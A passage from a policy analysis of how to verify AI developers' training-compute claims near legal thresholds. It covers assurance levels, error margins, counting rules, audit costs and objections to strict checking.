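But the developers in the top two rows are far below any legal limit, and they can show this with little work. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, half of the 1.4 million a developer would need to reach the EU limit even if its chips ran at full speed with 8-bit numbers. If the developer used no other chip-hours, a verifier could confirm from the cloud provider's bills in a day or two that it stayed below the limit.

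CARB makes much the same argument about emissions. It accepts that fixed costs weigh more on smaller companies but expects no sizeable effect, because SB 253 applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. It estimates that reporting and assurance together cost less than 0.02% of that amount. New York's AI law likewise reserves some of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A fee of $316,000 would be about 0.06% of $500 million.

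The argument is strong for the state limits of 10²⁶ operations, since a company that spends $140 million on chips for one model is not small. It is weaker for the EU's limit, because a start-up with a few dozen employees could raise $14 million. A company that modifies someone else's model can also take on duties if the modification uses a third of the original compute. If the original model took 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is under $5 million of chip time, and reasonable assurance at the same fee would add nearly 7% to that cost.

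As computing gets cheaper, more such companies will come close to the limit. If the price of an operation halves, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP will cost $7 million. The verifier's fee will hardly change, so it will roughly double as a percentage of the run's cost.

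## Choosing the level for a claim near a threshold

Most developers near a compute limit could afford reasonable assurance, but not every claim needs it. The choice between reasonable and limited assurance depends on whether an error could change the developer's legal duties, how large an error must be to count, what the more thorough check would prevent, and what the verifier already knows about the developer's records.

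### Where an error could change the result

A compute limit sorts models into two groups, so an error matters mainly if it puts a model in the wrong one. The European Commission's guidelines accept a true total up to 30% above or below the reported figure. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the legal result is therefore uncertain for any reported figure between these two:

10²⁵ / 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

10²⁵ / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP

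Claims in this band that exceed the limit need little assurance, because the developer has already accepted the extra duties. If a developer reports 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the true total is 9 × 10²⁴, it is doing work the law doesn't require, so it has a strong incentive to find the mistake itself.

Claims just below the threshold need the most assurance. A developer that reports 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes on no extra duties, and it saves money if the figure is too low. If the true total is over the threshold, a model could reach the public without the testing and risk assessment that the law requires.

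There are exceptions. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original developer reports 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure is 9 × 10²⁴, the modifier's allowance appears to be 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of the correct 3 × 10²⁴. A claim can also be far above the EU limit but just below the state limits, as with a total of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

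The band is wider if the developer's estimate is rougher than the guidelines allow. Hardware-based and architecture-based estimates can differ by a factor of two, and if the true total were twice the reported figure, the band would start lower, at 5 × 10²⁴. The gap is usually smaller. Erben and colleagues report 23 pairs of estimates in which the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4, with wide variation.

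| Largest error the developer might have made | Lowest reported figure that could hide a total over 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 30% | 7.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 40% | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 100% (a factor of two) | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |

A developer can narrow the band by calculating more carefully. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to Erben and colleagues, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a detailed count that allows for long texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, suggests in its *Issue Brief* starting with a rough method, then using the result and the threshold to decide whether more precision is worthwhile. That seems sensible, since the extra arithmetic costs very little compared with hiring a verifier.

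But none of these percentages limits how much compute a developer could leave out of its claim. At 40% utilisation, the invented developer's 12.0 million chip-hours could have produced 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it had claimed only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a smaller model, it would still have had enough chip-hours to exceed the limit. A verifier should therefore check the developer's total chip-hours before relying on a low claim.

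### How large an error counts

The verifier in the worked example treated the omission, about 25% of the reported figure, as material because it assumed that the Commission's 30% margin covers only imprecise estimates. The developer could argue that the margin also covers omissions. A 30% margin around its figure extends to 1.05 × 10²⁵, above the true total of 1.01 × 10²⁵, so the developer would have followed the guidelines even though its model was over the limit.

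Emissions verifiers distinguish misstatements, which include omissions, from uncertainty. ISO 14064-3, in the text from the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality, defines uncertainty as the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to a quantity. In a compute claim, a poor guess at utilisation creates uncertainty about the total, but leaving out a whole category of work is a misstatement, whatever its size.

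However, those definitions come from an emissions standard, and the Commission wrote the criteria for compute. Until the Commission says whether omissions count as estimation error, a verifier cannot safely call this omission material.

Paying for reasonable assurance would not settle the dispute. The extra work might show that the developer left out 2.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP rather than 2.0 × 10²⁴, but the two sides would still disagree about whether the omission counts. ISO 14064-3 rules out changing the level to deal with inadequate criteria and tells the verifier to raise the problem with whoever created them, which here is the Commission.

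The counting rules can matter more than the level of assurance. Applying three sets of rules to the same records gives different totals for the invented model.

| Counting rules | What they would include | Total | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The main training run | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| European Commission | The main run and the text generation | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues | The main run, the text generation and the experiments | About 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

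The Frontier Model Forum would leave out discarded versions of a model and calculations repeated to save memory. It doesn't mention generated text, so the first row excludes it too, on the assumption that a developer following the forum's advice would do the same. The forum would also accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.

Casper and colleagues want developers to count all the computation they use on a project, and regard the forum's exclusions as loopholes. They would let the developer subtract work that only reduces risks to society, but they might add the computation used to train the 400-billion-parameter model that wrote the text, which could exceed everything else in the table. The last row assumes that the experiments ran at 40% utilisation.

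Casper and colleagues are less strict about precision than about what developers must count. They accept reasonable estimates where exact data are not practical to get, provided the developer documents them, and suggest that regulators publish tolerable margins of error. These priorities suit a threshold, because leaving out a category of work always makes the reported total too low, whereas a bad estimate of utilisation could make it too high or too low.

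A fixed percentage is still a poor measure of materiality near a limit. What matters there is the error that would take the claim over it:

smallest error that matters = (limit − reported figure) / reported figure

| Reported figure | Error that reaches 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 43% |
| 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 23% |
| 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 11% |
| 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 4% |

In the last row, the verifier would have to rule out an error of 4%, which may be impossible. Erben and colleagues point out that both methods only approximate the true count, partly because software settings and the chips' own instructions affect it. Switching to limited assurance would not help, because materiality is the same at both levels. A developer this close to the limit might as well notify the Commission.

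Even how a developer combines two estimates can decide the result. Erben and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower number. If the two methods give 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10²⁴, which is under the limit, but the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is over it. Regulators would need to settle such details before anyone could verify a close claim.

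### Whether the deeper check is worth its price

Once the criteria are clear, the choice between the levels becomes partly a matter of arithmetic. Reasonable assurance is worth buying if:

fall in the chance of an undetected wrong claim × loss from a wrong claim > extra cost

In the estimate from the previous section, reasonable assurance costs $256,000 more than limited assurance in fees and $140,000 more in the developer's own time, or $396,000 altogether. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the claim is on the wrong side of the limit. With the detection rates used earlier, also invented, limited assurance misses two-thirds of wrong claims and reasonable assurance misses one-sixth:

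0.20 × (2/3 − 1/6) = 0.10

$396,000 / 0.10 ≈ $4.0 million

The deeper check is therefore worthwhile if a wrong claim would cause a loss of more than about $4 million. That figure rises quickly as the claim becomes less doubtful.

| Chance that the claim is on the wrong side | Loss at which reasonable assurance pays |
|---|---|
| 20% | $4.0 million |
| 5% | $15.8 million |
| 1% | $79 million |

The break-even loss is higher if limited assurance works better than assumed. For example, a verifier who asks an honest, well-informed developer about every item on the Commission's list might catch two-thirds of wrong claims, which would raise the break-even loss at a 20% chance of error to $11.9 million. The case for reasonable assurance therefore depends largely on the risk that a developer's staff don't know the answers or don't want to give them.

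For the developer, the most obvious loss is a fine. The AI Act's maximum is €15 million ($16.5 million at an assumed rate of $1.10 to the euro), or 3% of turnover if that is higher. Suppose the Commission later discovers a quarter of the wrong claims that verifiers miss, always imposes the maximum, and never fines a developer whose verifier caught the error first:

0.10 × 0.25 × $16.5 million ≈ $413,000

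The expected saving is barely more than the extra $396,000 that reasonable assurance costs. If the Commission discovers only one in ten mistakes, the expected saving falls to $165,000, and the developer is better off with limited assurance. A developer with a turnover of €5 billion faces a maximum fine of €150 million, so its expected saving is about $1.65 million even at one in ten. Actual fines for an honest mistake would presumably be below the maximum, which weakens the incentive for developers of every size to choose reasonable assurance.

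The public's loss is harder to estimate. A legislature that imposes duties on large models presumably thinks compliance is worth at least what it costs. By that reasoning, the public loses at least as much as the developer saves each time a model wrongly escapes the duties.

A model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ limit as posing systemic risk, so a low count doesn't always exempt it. An omission matters more when it hides a model several times over the limit. A developer that claims modest compute but has millions of unexplained chip-hours could therefore deserve closer attention than one that has carefully counted 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

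Because the developer bears only part of the loss, it will tend to choose too little assurance if the law lets it choose. Companies that choose the level for their own emissions reports mostly buy limited assurance, and AI developers would probably do the same.

### What a track record changes

ISO advises against starting an assurance programme with limited assurance. This advice suits AI developers because assurance on compute claims would be new to all of them, and in most cases no outsider would have tested the job log.

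ISO's example of reasonable assurance every five years needs more adjustment for compute claims. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, estimate that the computation used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would increase about a thousandfold between two reasonable assurance engagements. A compute claim also covers a single model rather than a year, and one developer may release several models in a few months.

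It would make more sense to repeat the deeper check when something changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, recommends that assurance lapse or drop to a lower level when the facts behind it change materially. For a compute claim, such changes could include a new cloud provider, a new system for logging jobs, or a new way of producing training data.

Suppose the invented developer corrects its first claim after a reasonable assurance engagement. It then trains a second model on the same chips, with the same job log, and claims 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Limited assurance could be enough for the second claim if the verifier confirms that nobody has weakened the controls over the log. But if the developer has moved its text generation to a second provider, the verifier's earlier findings cover only part of the work, and another reasonable assurance engagement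 is justified.

A developer with many small models could benefit most from this approach, because one thorough test of its job log would support limited assurance on all of them.

An opinion can also become unreliable after the verifier has signed it. If new facts undermine a signed opinion on emissions, ISO 14064-3 requires the verifier to act, including by telling the client and whoever runs the programme. A rule for compute claims would need the same requirement, in case an employee reveals a hidden cluster a year later, and would have to name the authority the verifier must warn.

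### Alternative designs

A regulator could require reasonable assurance near the limit and limited assurance further below it. This reserves the most expensive work for claims where a small omission has legal consequences. It also spares developers that work if their claims are low and they had too few chips to reach the limit. The drawback is that it creates a second boundary, and some developers will report figures just below it, such as 7.6 × 10²⁴ if reasonable assurance starts at 7.7 × 10²⁴. An error at that point would have to exceed 30% to hide a model over the limit, so small errors matter less near the new boundary than near the limit.

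Limited assurance for every claim would be simpler and cheaper, and it has a precedent in the EU's corporate reporting rules. If it included questions about each kind of computation, it could catch many honest omissions. But for claims near the threshold, it relies on statements from the people who gain from a low figure. At the detection rates used above, limited assurance would miss about 13 of 20 wrong claims, and reasonable assurance would miss about 3.

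While the criteria remain unsettled, agreed-upon procedures have the advantage that the verifier does not have to judge the total. The Commission could write a list of checks, such as comparing the cloud provider's bills with the job log and counting the tokens in every batch of generated text. The verifier would report only the results, so it would not need to know whether the 30% margin covers omissions. ISO 14064-3 calls for exact findings in such engagements. For example, the verifier should report that the bills show 2.8 million more chip-hours than the claim, not that the two figures are close.

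This option leaves the hard decisions to the Commission, which would have to agree to the list and take responsibility for any gaps in it. Verifiers should also refuse checks that depend on subjective judgement, which could rule out checking whether an experiment "contributed" to a model's capabilities.

ISO also allows mixed engagements, so a verifier could give reasonable assurance on the main training run and carry out agreed checks on the text generation. But readers might remember only the words "reasonable assurance", which would apply to the part of the claim that was easiest to get right.

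The strictest design would treat any unassured claim in the band as over the limit. A developer that reports 8.1 × 10²⁴ could then either accept the extra duties or obtain a reasonable assurance opinion. The EU's carbon border levy gives importers a similar choice between default values and verified emissions. The party with the records has to produce the evidence, and a developer that wants to keep its logs private can accept the duties instead.

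Under this design, even honest developers would face a limit of 7.7 × 10²⁴ instead of 10²⁵ if they could not afford the check. The Commission would probably need a further legal act to introduce the design.

Raising the limit would ease that burden. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's to 10²⁶ because they think the present limit captures too many models. The band would then start at 7.7 × 10²⁵. At that level, renting chips for one run costs over $100 million at the prices used in the previous section, so few developers could claim they can't afford a verifier's fee.

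Casper and colleagues propose another safeguard, a separate limit on development cost. In the example, 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about $14 million of chip rental. The main run and the text generation together cost $17.4 million, which is 24% over that amount, while their computation was only 1% over the compute limit. The cost overrun is larger because generating text used the chips less efficiently. Bills are also easier to audit than counts of operations. But Erben and colleagues warn that chips get cheaper every year and that there is no standard for which costs to include.

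The most defensible approach is to require developers whose claims fall between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and the limit either to obtain reasonable assurance or to accept the duties. Below that band, developers with enough chips to have exceeded the limit would need limited assurance. This approach depends on the Commission first saying what the 30% margin covers. Until then, agreed-upon procedures would produce useful evidence without asking verifiers to give opinions they cannot support.

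### A scale for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* divides AI audits into four levels and relates them to limited and reasonable assurance. AVERI, a nonprofit institute, published the paper at the institute's launch in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The audits would cover a company's safety and security, and its use of computation is only one part of that.

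| Level | Evidence | Can it find undisclosed training runs? | Rough cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Mostly the company's own statements | No | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Mostly direct evidence, assuming no deception | No | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Access to all systems, with continuous monitoring | Yes, major ones | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
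| 4, very high | Checks designed to withstand active cheating | Yes, even fairly small ones | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The proposal treats level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It recommends higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, and this recommendation supports deeper checks on claims just below a limit. Under the proposal, auditors at the lower levels would take claims about computation largely on trust.

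This suggests that checking completeness could cost more than the $316,000 estimated in the worked example. The reasonable assurance engagement in that example accounts for every chip-hour, which the audit proposal reserves mainly for level 3. The estimate is much lower than the cost of level 3 because the engagement covers one figure, looks back over six months and does not involve permanent monitoring. If the fee were $3 million and the claim had a 20% chance of being wrong, reasonable assurance would be justified only if an error would cause a loss of about $31 million or more.

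### Objections to strict checking

Some critics think training compute is too crude a measure to be worth measuring precisely. The AI developer Cohere argues in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that better data and training methods let small models outperform larger ones. One of its examples is Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Risk also depends on where people use a model. Cohere compares a compute limit to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, without considering whether it runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

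Developers can also exploit the weak link between training compute and capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a highly capable model without exceeding a training compute limit, including reusing parts of existing models and using more computation when the model answers questions. None of the laws it examines attaches duties to computation used for answering questions.

Heim and Koessler support compute limits but take a similar view of precision. They see compute as an initial filter to decide which models need scrutiny. Since training compute grows about fourfold a year, they consider the exact method of measurement "not critical". At that pace, an error of 25% equals about two months of growth, and a factor of two equals six months. The argument is good for developers whose next model will cross the limit anyway, but weaker for a developer that keeps every model it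 releases just below the limit.

Ansari notes that the EU's compute threshold depends on at least three assumptions: that regulators can get reliable compute figures, that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will stay useful as AI advances. Assurance helps only with the first. If the threshold is in the wrong place, it will put models in the wrong group even when their compute figures have been verified.

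The objection is a persuasive reason not to spend heavily on distinguishing 9.9 × 10²⁴ from 1.01 × 10²⁵, but it is a weak reason not to check for omissions, because even a crude filter fails if developers can leave out half of their compute. Cohere asks for clearer rules on how to count operations, limits that adjust over time, and other measures of risk, and does not argue for loose counting. It also expects developers to game a fixed limit, which is a reason to check their figures.

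Another objection is that verifiers would see trade secrets. Erben and colleagues consider a model's design and the size of its training data more sensitive than records of chip use, and prefer hardware-based measurement partly for that reason. However, a verifier can't tell from chip records alone whether a job generated training text or answered customers, and would have to look at more sensitive material to find out.

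Other industries already give outsiders controlled access to such material. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites company mergers, where separate teams examine confidential files in isolated digital rooms and take no part in business decisions that could exploit what they learn. AI auditors could also use monitored devices and face penalties for leaks. The harder problem is that several competing developers might have to share the same few specialists. Dividing the work among firms would limit what each one learns but make the whole claim harder to understand.

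The shortage of verifiers is the most practical objection. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that the kind of audit it proposes does not exist yet, and that many of the people with the right skills own shares in the companies they would examine. It also cites rules from other fields that cap the share of a firm's income from one client, typically at 10% or 15%. A firm that charges one developer $316,000 would need total fees of at least $2.1 million a year to stay within the 15% limit.

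Checking a compute claim takes a narrower set of skills than auditing a whole company. If 20 claims a year required reasonable assurance and each took 80 person-days, the work would take 1,600 person-days a year. About eight people could do it, five of them specialists in large computing clusters. An accounting firm could hire them, or subcontract the log analysis to a technical firm and take responsibility for the opinion.

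Nobody knows how many claims there would be. Erben and colleagues' projections for three dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The number just below that threshold is even harder to estimate because those developers don't have to notify anyone. A regulator could limit the demand at first by requiring reasonable assurance only for each developer's largest model in the band. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests reporting one entry every six months for the best version of each underlying model.
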